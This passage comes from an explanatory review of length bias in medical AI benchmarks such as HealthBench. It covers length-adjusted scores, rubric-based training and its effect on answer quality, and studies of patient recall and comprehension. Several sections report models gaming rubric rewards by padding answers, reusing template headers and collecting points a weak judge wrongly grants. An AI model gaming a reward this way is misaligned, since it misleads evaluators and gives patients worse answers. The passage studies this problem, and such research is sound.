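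These averages are for the benchmark's questions at the settings OpenAI tested. They will differ when a user asks for a brief reply or an app instructs the model to keep answers short.

### What happened when answers became very short

GPT-6 Sol and Luna are a useful test of the straight line because both write far less than the GPT-5.6 models of the same names. If only length had changed, the line would predict how much their raw scores would fall.

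| Model and benchmark | Change in length | Predicted change in raw score | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, HealthBench | −787 | −4.7 | −8.5 |
| Luna, HealthBench | −675 | −4.0 | −5.4 |
| Sol, Hard | −777 | −6.1 | −9.0 |
| Luna, Hard | −682 | −5.3 | −6.0 |
| Sol, Professional | −1,655 | −4.9 | −4.6 |
| Luna, Professional | −1,270 | −3.7 | +1.4 |
| Sol, Consensus | −773 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Luna, Consensus | −662 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

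Scores on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard fell by more than the linear length adjustments predict. OpenAI notes that these answers are shorter than those it used to calibrate the adjustments, and attributes the losses to missing details that the rubrics reward. A plausible explanation is that answers gain points quickly at first and more slowly as they get longer. The first few hundred characters can cover the items worth the most points, leaving only minor ones for later paragraphs. A linear adjustment would then add too little to the scores of very short answers and subtract too much from those of very long ones.

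The models may also have become somewhat worse at these questions. Professional is evidence against a general decline, because Sol's score fell about as much as the line predicts and Luna's raw score rose even though its answers were more than a third shorter. But Professional tests different tasks, so a decline on HealthBench's questions is still possible. Running GPT-6 Sol at a higher verbosity setting would test this more directly.

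In practice, cutting useful content has lost more points than the bonus for short answers adds. GPT-6 Sol received a bonus of 6.1 points on HealthBench, but its adjusted score was still 3.8 points below its predecessor's. The formula could still reward a model for saying too little, because a blank answer that triggers no deductions would get 12 points on HealthBench, almost as many as physicians got without AI help, and almost 16 on Hard.

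However, the bonus favors shorter answers in comparisons between models. The adjustment narrows GPT-6 Sol's gap behind Astra from 9.8 points to 5.1. Whether that is fair depends on how much the omitted details matter to the person asking, and OpenAI fitted the adjustment to rubric scores, not to readers' judgments.

### Why Consensus barely rewards length

On HealthBench Consensus, 500 extra characters add only 0.20 points, about a fifteenth of the gain on HealthBench. This may be because its few, widely agreed criteria cover essentials that any sound answer includes, so a longer answer has nothing important to add. Alternatively, scores near 95% may leave little room to rise.

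A rough way to test the second reading is to compare each length penalty with the points that a strong model still misses. For Astra's adjusted scores, the penalty for an extra 500 characters equals about 7% of the missing points on HealthBench (41.7 points), 6% on Hard (63.4), 4% on Professional (35.3) and 4% on Consensus (4.5). By this measure, Consensus rewards length about as much as Professional does, so its small penalty alone is weak evidence that length doesn't matter for the essentials.

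But a ceiling doesn't stop scores from falling. If long answers had earned Consensus points by covering more, much shorter ones should have lost some. GPT-6 Sol's answers were 44% shorter than its predecessor's, yet its raw Consensus score rose from 95.3 to 95.8. Luna's rose by the same amount. An answer of under 1,000 characters can evidently meet nearly all of the Consensus criteria.

Older results also suggest that Consensus, which is based on criteria physicians agree on, measures something other than coverage. In 2025, OpenAI reported that the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored higher than GPT-4o on HealthBench (42.5 versus 32.0) and Hard (10.8 versus 0.0), but lower on Consensus (82.6 versus 88.7).

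The evidence therefore favors the first reading, although the ceiling makes Consensus nearly useless for ranking the best models. However, scores would also stay high as answers shrink if the judge credited them for content they don't contain, as the judges in Fan and Yoon's deletion test often did. Physicians would have to check a sample of the short answers to rule this out.

### One slope for different questions and languages

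The length adjustment is an average over thousands of conversations, and the right amount probably varies a great deal between them. There is some sign of this in HealthBench, where the adjustment is 2.99 overall but 3.92 for Hard, which makes up a fifth of the conversations. The other 4,000 must therefore average about 2.8, assuming OpenAI fitted both lines to the same runs. Individual questions can differ much more. In the invented calf-pain example, the long answer scored 40 points more than the short one. If it were 1,500 characters longer, the adjustment would remove only 9 of those points.

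The length adjustment is linear, so only a model's average response length affects its total adjustment. A model that writes 500 characters about a mild cold and 3,500 about a complicated drug interaction gets the same total adjustment as one that writes 2,000 about each. Matching length to the question is an important skill in a medical chatbot, but the adjustment neither rewards nor penalizes it, so any benefit has to come through the raw score.

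Counting characters also distorts comparisons across languages, because Chinese needs far fewer characters than English to express the same thing. If a Chinese answer took 700 characters to convey what an English one conveys in 2,000, the formula would give the Chinese answer a 7.8-point bonus just for its writing system. This matters little when every model answers the same conversations in the same languages, because all of them get a similar bonus. But the bonus would badly distort a comparison between English and Chinese versions of a benchmark, unless a separate line were fitted for each language.

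### Applying the adjustment to other companies' models

Anthropic uses OpenAI's method in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026). The model's raw scores are well above Astra's, but the adjustment removes the lead.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.1 | 57.8 | 73.4 | 59.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

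Anthropic's card doesn't give answer lengths, but they can be estimated from the size of the length adjustment. If Anthropic used OpenAI's length penalties unchanged, Opus 5's answers averaged about 3,600 characters on HealthBench and 6,600 on Professional, roughly twice as long as Astra's. The Professional estimate is also far above the longest average for that benchmark in OpenAI's tables, which is 4,863 characters for GPT-5.1. If extra text raises scores less and less as answers get longer, a linear penalty subtracts too much from Opus 5's Professional score.

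The slope could also be wrong for Claude at any length. It describes how many points OpenAI's models gain when they write more, and the same amount of added text from Claude might contain more relevant material or less. Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the answers. A different judge can shift scores by several points, as the two results for o3 showed, and Opus 4.8 may give more or fewer points for added text than the judge used for OpenAI's line.

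For these reasons, the half-point difference between Opus 5 and Astra on HealthBench doesn't show which model gives better medical answers. The raw gap of 10 points doesn't either, since much of it may come from length. A fair comparison would require running Claude at several verbosity settings, fitting a separate line to its results, and using the same judge for both companies' models. In the meantime, publishing average lengths would let readers try a different slope.

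Some health rankings avoid the problem by leaving HealthBench out. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* combines six other evaluations that cover skills such as medical knowledge, work with long patient records and avoiding false claims. It reports output tokens per task separately from the score. The index is less useful for judging how well a model answers a patient, because it mainly tests knowledge and professional tasks.

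## What happens to length and quality during training

Training on rubrics reliably raises rubric scores. *ConRub-Med* (2026), for example, used 5,166 training questions and reached 39.0 on HealthBench Hard. Because the test measures what the training rewards, researchers also need to judge the answers by another standard. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same judges compare answers with and without the rubric, and the preference between models reversed.

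### One model, a weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical questions. They trained it twice, changing only the model that judged the answers. One run used GPT-4o-mini, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and more expensive. A separate panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers only for evaluation. A criterion counted as met only if all three judged it met.

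Answers grew in both runs, to 2.8 times their original length with the strong judge and 4.1 times with the weak one. In the strong-judge run, the average rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or from about 350 English words to 960. If the weak-judge run started from the same length, its answers ended at around 8,600 characters, which is roughly 1,700 to 2,100 tokens. Training cut answers off at 2,000 tokens, so they might have grown longer without the limit.

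The weak judge also gave many points that the panel thought undeserved. Early in training, all three panel models rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. The panel's score rose from 25 to 38 out of 100 by step 250 of about 475, then fell to 36. The training judge's score kept rising, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop training. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the panel's score peaked near the end. When the researchers used the weak judge to train larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share again rose by about 25 percentage points.

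The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and calculated how much less likely it would have been to write them from the question alone. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write what rubrics reward. In the weak-judge run, it was smallest at step 250, when the panel's score peaked. But the measure can't detect padding that the rubric rewards. In the strong-judge run, the gap kept shrinking while the answers nearly tripled in length.

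### Opposite verdicts with and without the rubric

The strong-judge run is more informative because most of its points were earned. The panel models compared the trained and original models' answers to 500 questions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. Both methods gave a clear majority winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of these (70%) the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

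The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The last column gives the corresponding changes on HealthBench.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
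| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness, the quality that rubrics reward most directly, clearly improved. All three judges agreed on this pattern, and each preferred the original model on between 68% and 73% of the questions.

Quality fell less when the training judge was more accurate. In a comparison of all the runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In two matching runs on science questions, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

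### What the extra text contained

The gains varied widely by type of criterion. The table gives the share of available points that the original and trained models earned in the strong-judge run. The last column gives each share's correlation with answer length during training.

| What the item checks | Original | Trained | Gain in percentage points | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
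| A topic comes up | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 | 0.30 |
| Several things appear | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 | 0.32 |
| A specific statement appears | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 | 0.37 |
| A safety disclaimer appears | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 | 0.42 |
| Style and communication | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 | 0.11 |
| **All presence-based items** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** | **+14.9** | **0.525** |
| The content is correct | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 | 0.07 |
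| Something is absent | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 | −0.09 |
| **All absence-based items** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** | **−2.0** | **−0.005** |

The judges' safety rating fell slightly despite the large gain on disclaimers. Telling more patients to consult a professional evidently didn't make the answers look safer to judges who didn't have the rubric.

Specific statements account for about 46% of the total improvement in score, against 22% for disclaimers. Their gain was smaller than that of disclaimers, but they carry about half of the points in these rubrics. The trained model used some of the added length to state more of the facts that the rubrics reward.

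The trained model's answers also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model extract the factual claims from answers to 200 of the questions. Answers that earned more presence-based points than usual for their question tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with these points (−0.01). Longer answers therefore seem to contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims.

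The factual correctness scale counts errors, so an answer with one or two wrong claims gets about 5 and an answer with five or more gets 1. If an answer doubles in length and its error rate stays the same, its rating falls. Counting errors makes sense for patients, because each false claim can mislead them. But the 0.85-point drop in factual correctness is weak evidence that the model made more errors per statement.

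As a next step, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest training the same model on rubrics with different proportions of presence-based items to test whether presence-based points cause the growth.

### A smaller effect on HealthBench

The same trained model changed less on HealthBench, where its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters and its score rose by almost 10 points. The last column below adjusts these scores for length, using OpenAI's adjustment of 2.99 points per 500 characters.

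| Stage of training | Average length | HealthBench score | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2,067 | 21.2 | 20.8 |
| Step 75 | 2,692 | 25.2 | 21.1 |
| Step 175 | 3,037 | 27.8 | 21.6 |
| Step 275 | 3,254 | 30.0 | 22.5 |
| Step 375 | 3,400 | 31.4 | 23.0 |
| End of training | 3,444 | 30.8 | 22.2 |

Adjusting for answer length shrinks the HealthBench gain from 9.6 points to 1.4. This estimate is rough because OpenAI fitted the adjustment line to its own, much stronger models, but it suggests that a model could achieve most of the gain by writing more.

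The score levels off around step 375, while the answers get slightly longer. The increase is only 44 characters, so it is weak evidence about whether a model keeps padding its answers once padding no longer increases the reward.

Judges without the rubric still slightly preferred the original model, choosing it in 57% of the 718 conversations where both methods produced a clear winner. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the milder results with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but that can't explain the milder rubric-free ratings, because those judges never saw the rubrics and the model never trained on them. More likely, the model's tendency to write long answers only partly carried over because HealthBench's conversations differ from the training questions.

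### How far to trust judges without a rubric

The finding that quality fell depends on the judgment of language models, since no physicians or patients compared the answers. The instructions to those models favored short answers. The models had to rate conciseness before giving an overall score, and the top conciseness rating required that "every sentence earns its place". The prompt ended with a warning that an answer with many items, several of them wrong, should score below a shorter and fully accurate one. A judge that follows these instructions will probably prefer the original model more often than a neutral reader would. Repeating the comparison without the conciseness rating and the warning would show the size of this effect.

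But such instructions don't guarantee that the shorter answer wins. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran similar blind comparisons between an untrained model and versions trained on rubrics. Its judges also had to consider unnecessary length, but last, after whether the answer addressed the question, suited the person asking and was accurate. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

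| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| General dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

The two judges reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same science answers, so a result from a single judge deserves little weight. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, as did all three judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used. That preference is therefore fairly well supported, though its size depends on the judge and the prompt.

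Another weakness is that Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting. Because training involves chance, a second run might produce longer or shorter answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated each of its main training runs three times and found the same pattern every time.

### Whether length itself does the damage

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched off, on medical rubrics from the same public collection, RubricHub. It measured "coverage", the ordinary HealthBench score, and "appropriateness", the score on the HealthBench Consensus criteria, which check whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular user. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from 3,000 characters to 11,700, which is almost 2,000 English words. When a user wrote only "My baby has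 a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

Judges from different developers agreed that coverage rose and appropriateness fell, but they disagreed on how much, so the size of the loss in appropriateness is uncertain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, measured a loss of 28 points, while a judge from the same family as the training judge measured a loss of 8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with individual physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), but it did worst on the theme about whether an answer's level of detail suits the question (0.45 against 0.57).

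An obvious explanation is that the answers became worse because they became so long. The paper rejects it, concluding that "length is the vehicle, not the cause". On its account, the fault lies in adding up points, because a model can make up for a missed decision with easy extras. To test this, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed other parts of the training:

| Training | Average length | Coverage | Appropriateness |
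|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Additive reward | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Additive reward, maximum length halved | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Additive reward, critical items worth three times as much | 12,400 | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Additive reward, strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| One overall rating for the whole rubric | 10,700 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
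| Groups of criteria that count only if all are met | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |

Making answers 42% shorter hardly improved appropriateness. Combining the same criteria differently raised it by 9 to 11 points, although the answers remained very long. The paper's own remedy, which rewrites the groups to follow the phases of a clinical protocol, did about as well, scoring 36.8. The training questions don't seem to be the cause either. When the researchers trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers from the same collection, with no reward for adding up points, appropriateness rose to 66.3.

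This is good evidence that the scoring rule matters apart from length, but weaker evidence that length is harmless. The "shorter" answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the original length, so the test compared long answers with very long ones. The two alternative scoring rules recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the models trained with them still wrote more than 10,000 characters. The one model in the table that stayed near its original length kept most of its appropriateness, but the length penalty also prevented it from learning much.

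The measure also depends partly on length, because one of the Consensus criteria requires that a referral to emergency care not be overly verbose. A better test would train a model on the additive reward while capping its answers at 3,000 characters. If appropriateness still collapsed, length could hardly be the cause.

Appropriateness, scored on the same criteria in all four subjects, fell most in medicine, by 28.9 points. It fell by 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers attribute the larger decline in medicine to rubrics that heavily reward both naming items and adding unrequested detail. The science rubrics mostly require derivations, which a model can't produce just by mentioning a term. This explanation is consistent with the editing test's results, but with only four subjects it's hard to separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the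 tasks.

### When quality starts to fall

Stopping training early might help, since a model could learn useful habits before it learns tricks, and results from longer training partly support this. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics for 600 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to HealthBench Hard. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and averaged 28.2 from step 400 onward, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72.

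Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Yang and colleagues argue that this happens because rubrics reuse general items such as "well-organized", so a template that satisfies one of them earns points on every question. In their science run, every late answer reached the maximum length. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step made such templates a less reliable way to earn points. This change barely affected the peak score but kept the late average at 30.1.

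Appropriateness can fall much sooner than the rubric score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tracked appropriateness during a new set of runs, where it dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. The two studies used different models and settings, so their step counts don't match exactly. But a developer who stops training when the HealthBench score peaks could easily stop after most of the loss in appropriateness has happened.

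### What affects how much answers grow

How much answers grow depends on the training setup, and even a model that already writes long answers can start writing much longer ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Qwen3-4B's answers were over 40% longer than Qwen2.5-7B's before training. Training nearly quadrupled the length of Qwen3-4B's answers, while the strong-judge run nearly tripled the length of Qwen2.5-7B's. Part of the difference in growth may come from the maximum length, which was 8,192 tokens for Qwen3-4B and 2,000 for Qwen2.5-7B.

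Shorter training limits the growth in answer length but doesn't prevent it. In the strong-judge run, answers to HealthBench questions were 9% longer after 25 steps, and more than half of the total growth came in the first 125 steps.

Penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior limits answer length only if the penalty is strong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested three penalty strengths. Answers still averaged over 12,000 characters with the two weaker penalties but stayed near 4,000 with the strongest.

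The rubric can also discourage length directly. *Health-SCORE* condensed physicians' criteria into 29 reusable ones, and a language model picks those that suit each conversation. One criterion is that an answer shouldn't be long, redundant or overly detailed, and another is that it shouldn't contain invented clinical information. Each conversation gets 11.5 criteria on average, all with equal weight. Where the length criterion applies, it rewards cutting filler, but a longer answer that fails it still scores higher if it meets two more content criteria. On health-data tasks graded with physicians' rubrics, models trained on these criteria scored about as well as models trained on the physicians' rubrics.

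*Health-SCORE* also put the chosen criteria in the model's prompt during training. This might reduce padding, because the model can address the criteria directly instead of guessing at them and covering many possible items to raise its score. The researchers found that including the criteria made training faster and steadier, which fits this idea.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested RuscaRL, a method that gives the model rubric criteria to guide its answers during training but keeps the additive reward. The trained model's answers to test questions, written without the rubric, averaged 11,900 characters, slightly more than after ordinary rubric training. Seeing the criteria during training evidently isn't enough to keep later answers short if extra items still earn points.

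### Learning from the rubric without collecting points

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud et al., 2026) tested a way to train a model on rubrics without scoring its answers. It compared this method with ordinary GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, on the same 12,519 medical questions. In self-distillation, the teacher was a frozen copy of the model that saw both the question and the rubric. The model in training saw only the question and wrote an answer. At each token of its answer, it learned to match the teacher's predictions. No judge scored the answers, so an extra item could not earn the model points.

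GRPO made the Qwen2.5 models' answers much longer. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the teacher method reached its best score with answers about half as long as GRPO's. That score was slightly higher than GRPO's on questions from the training collection (37.0 against 35.5, both up from 25.1) but lower on HealthBench (30.1 against 32.9, both up from 23.5). Most of the benefit of these rubrics therefore didn't depend on GRPO's extra length, although some of the difference on HealthBench might.

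The advantage doesn't hold for every model. Rezaei and colleagues found that the teacher method didn't consistently produce shorter answers on Qwen3 models that reason before answering. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a version of it on Qwen3-4B with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Answers grew only from 3,000 to 4,700 characters, but coverage didn't improve (25.6, against 26.6 for the untrained model), and appropriateness fell to 41.7.

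Answers therefore commonly grow longer when a judge's marks on content-heavy rubrics are the reward. Combining the marks differently shortened the answers only a little, while a strong limit on drift or, on some models, the teacher method shortened them much more. It is still unclear how much guessing adds to the growth. Repeating the strong-judge run with the rubric in the prompt would help answer this, as long as the researchers then tested the model without it, since patients don't include a rubric with their questions.

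## What long answers do to patients' reading and understanding

The judges that marked down long answers in these training experiments were language models. Studies with people are a better guide to how such answers affect patients, but few test how well readers understand what a chatbot tells them. Much of the evidence on information overload comes from consultations with doctors, written lists of advice and hospital comparison tables.

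### Length, difficulty and amount of information

Long answers can cause trouble in three ways that are easy to confuse. They have more words, their words and sentences may be harder, and they may contain more separate facts and instructions. The usual measures of readability cover only the difficulty of the words and sentences. The most common one, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

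grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Here is an invented reply to the patient with a sore calf:

> Your calf may hurt because you sat still for a long time. It may also be a pulled muscle or a cramp. Some people get a clot in the leg after a flight. Drink plenty of water and put your leg up when you rest. See a doctor today. Do not rub the sore spot. On your next flight, get up and walk a bit.

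The passage has 65 words, 7 sentences and 74 syllables, which gives a grade of about 1.5, a level a seven-year-old could read. The formula uses only averages, so total length makes no difference. Ten paragraphs in the same style would run to 650 words and still get a grade of about 1.5, but the patient would have to find "See a doctor today" somewhere among them. A short text can also be hard to read. "Exclude deep venous thrombosis by compression ultrasonography" has only seven words but a grade of 17.

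Rubrics mostly reward the amount of information in a reply, which is separate from its length. The invented reply names four possible causes and gives five instructions in 65 words. Another reply could use the same 65 words to explain why a possible clot needs a check today, and the patient would have one thing to do instead of five.

Readability formulas also don't measure whether a reader understands the text or whether the text is correct, as *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* (2026) points out. That paper compared answers about primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder that causes high blood pressure. A word like "hyperaldosteronism" raises the grade level even if the answer explains it well.

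### How chatbot answers compare with the recommended levels

The American Medical Association recommends writing patient material at or below a sixth-grade level, and the US National Institutes of Health at or below an eighth-grade level. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) gave two chatbots 100 questions that physicians had answered on a telehealth website. They ran the questions in May 2025, with no special instructions.

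| Who answered | Average words | Average reading grade |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 194 | 9.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 477 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 889 | 11.3 |

Even the physicians missed both targets on average. The chatbots' answers were somewhat harder to read than the physicians', but the difference in length was much larger. At 200 words a minute, a physician's reply takes about one minute to read and Gemini's takes almost four and a half minutes.

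Many patients read more slowly than that. Burns and colleagues cite a US Department of Education figure that 54% of Americans aged 16 to 74 read below a sixth-grade level. They also cite an estimate that nearly nine in ten adults struggle with health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use the information needed for health decisions. Such estimates depend on the threshold used. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 36% of American adults with limited health literacy.

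Long answers aren't always the hardest to read. In *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026), Perplexity wrote 1,022 words, more than any chatbot except Claude (1,241), but its text was the easiest to read, scoring 59.3 on Flesch Reading Ease, where higher scores mean easier text. Microsoft Copilot wrote the fewest words (656), and its text was the hardest to read (47.1). The topic also matters. In *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs* (2026), which covers young people who have had melanoma, ChatGPT's answers to two questions were similar in length (539 and 522 words) but had reading grades of 12.6 and 9.1. A developer who gets a chatbot to use plainer words may therefore not shorten its answers.

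Some newer models give shorter answers. GPT-6 Astra's answers on HealthBench are about a third as long as Gemini's answers here, although the questions are different. After training with the strong judge, the small model wrote slightly more than Gemini.

### How much people remember

Patients forget a lot of what doctors tell them. The research on this mostly tests what they remember after a conversation with a doctor, and it doesn't involve chatbots. In *Factors associated with patient recall of key information*, Laws, Lee and colleagues (2018) recorded 189 outpatient visits and interviewed the patients a week later. The patients accurately recalled 49% of the decisions and recommendations. According to AARP (2018), an American organization for older people, the figure was 38% for patients who hadn't finished high school and 65% for those with a college degree. Immediate recall can also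 be low. In *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, a trial in emergency care, patients remembered about 10 statements from the discharge talk, or 28% of what the physician had said, which implies that the average talk contained around 37 statements.

*What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* did not confirm the common claim, which it repeats, that patients immediately forget 40% to 80% of what medical staff tell them. Its patients each had only one health problem, but a doctor who gave four instructions could still be almost certain that the patient would forget one or two.

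None of this shows that extra information makes people forget the rest. Older work by the psychologist Philip Ley, which *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* describes, comes closer. Among patients given two statements, 81.8% remembered both, while only 3.0% of those given seven or more remembered them all. Some drop is inevitable because a longer list gives patients more chances to forget something. But if they had remembered each statement as reliably as patients given two, about half would still have remembered all seven. The much lower actual figure suggests that each statement was harder to remember when there were more of them. However, patients who are told more may also be sicker or more anxious, which could affect their memory.

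Experiments can rule out that explanation. McDonald, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *Recalling and Intending to Enact Health Recommendations*, randomly assigned online participants to read different numbers of health recommendations, such as quitting smoking or eating more vegetables. Each came with a sentence or two of justification. The first experiment had 193 participants and up to 20 recommendations. The second had 266 participants and up to 12 recommendations, and it also asked which ones they planned to follow. These are the average effects of adding ten recommendations, calculated from the fitted lines:

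| Outcome | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number recalled | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Share recalled | −16 points | −49 points |
| Number participants planned to follow | Not measured | +0.6 |
| Share participants planned to follow | Not measured | −30 points |

People given longer lists remembered more in total, but most of the extra items had no effect. Ten more recommendations added less than one to the number of things people planned to do. A list of twelve recommendations was about 380 words long, shorter than ChatGPT's average answer in the telehealth comparison.

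McDonald and colleagues conclude that a long list of recommendations is fine if they are interchangeable, but that a short one is better if people need to remember all of them. Additive scoring treats a rubric's items as interchangeable, but for someone with a possible blood clot, remembering three extra tips about leg care doesn't make up for forgetting to see a doctor.

It's unclear whether longer lists lead to worse health. Wilson, Senay and colleagues (2015), in *When it Comes to Lifestyle Recommendations, More is Sometimes Less*, pooled 150 reports on programs that tried to change several habits at once. Programs with two or three recommendations did best, but the drop with four or more was generally small. More recent pooled results, however, link more recommendations to better outcomes. These programs differ from a single chatbot reply, so developers can't use the results to decide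 how many items an answer should contain.

Good organization can help people remember more of a long message. *Effects of Physicians' Information Giving on Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 234 students played patients receiving discharge information. Some heard it organized like a book, with the title and chapter headings before the details. They recalled 17% more than those who heard it without this structure, and 42% more among students with the least medical knowledge. Clear headings might undo some of the harm of a long chatbot answer, although headings on a screen may work differently from spoken ones.

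Memory may also matter less for a written answer than for a doctor's spoken advice, because the patient can reread the answer. But rereading helps only if the patient realizes they have missed or forgotten something and knows which part to look for.

### How extra information affects choices

People can also make worse choices when they have all the information. *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2006) reports three experiments in which 303 working-age adults chose between hospitals using data on cost and quality. In the first, people who saw less information understood the important figures better and more often chose a higher-quality hospital. In the second, people made better choices when only the more important measure was made easier to evaluate. In the third, they did better when higher numbers always meant better care. The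 benefits were particularly strong for people who were less comfortable with numbers.

Only the first of these experiments tested the amount of information, and it used hospital data, not advice about symptoms. The researchers could also decide in advance which figures mattered. A chatbot has to decide what matters for each patient, and cutting a sentence the patient needs could do more harm than leaving in a useless one.

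### What people took from chatbots in the Oxford study

The largest direct test of what people get from medical chatbots is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford (2026). The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

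When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. Using a chatbot didn't improve people's choice of care either.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so many users read the right answer and didn't use it. On average, the chatbots named 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, and users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. If users took all their conditions from the chatbot, they dropped about 31% of its correct suggestions and 44% of its wrong ones, which is only slightly better than choosing by chance.

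A completeness criterion awards points if the right condition appears in the answer, even if the patient can't pick it out. Listing more possible causes would often raise the score, but users already struggled to choose when given about two.

The study doesn't show that shorter answers would have helped, because the researchers didn't vary answer length. Some of the trouble started before the chatbot replied. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out relevant information. A good follow-up question would help more in those cases than a longer or shorter answer. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it's unclear whether people using them will do better.

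### Whether longer chatbot replies cause confusion

Research on length in other kinds of chatbot conversations is mixed. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined an AI tutor's replies to students who said they were confused. Longer replies were followed by less understanding and more renewed confusion. Replies that gave concrete explanations were followed by better understanding, even after accounting for length. However, the tutor may have written more for students with harder problems, so longer replies could reflect confusion rather than cause it.

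*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analyzed real conversations and found no consistent link between length alone and misunderstanding. In conversations about finance, longer replies were associated with less predicted misunderstanding when the wording was difficult, perhaps because they had room to explain the hard terms. The effect of information density reversed at around 150 to 200 words. A word limit could therefore increase misunderstanding if a chatbot met it by packing the same technical content into fewer sentences.

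Letting people ask questions might work better than putting everything in one reply. *ReLay* (2026) compared fixed plain-language summaries of research with interactive ones, and its 50 participants scored higher on a 12-point comprehension test with the interactive version. They sent only 3.5 messages per summary on average, and those who had longer conversations didn't gain significantly more. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of conversation length. A patient with symptoms may also not know what to ask.

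### NoteAid-Chatbot, trained on a comprehension test

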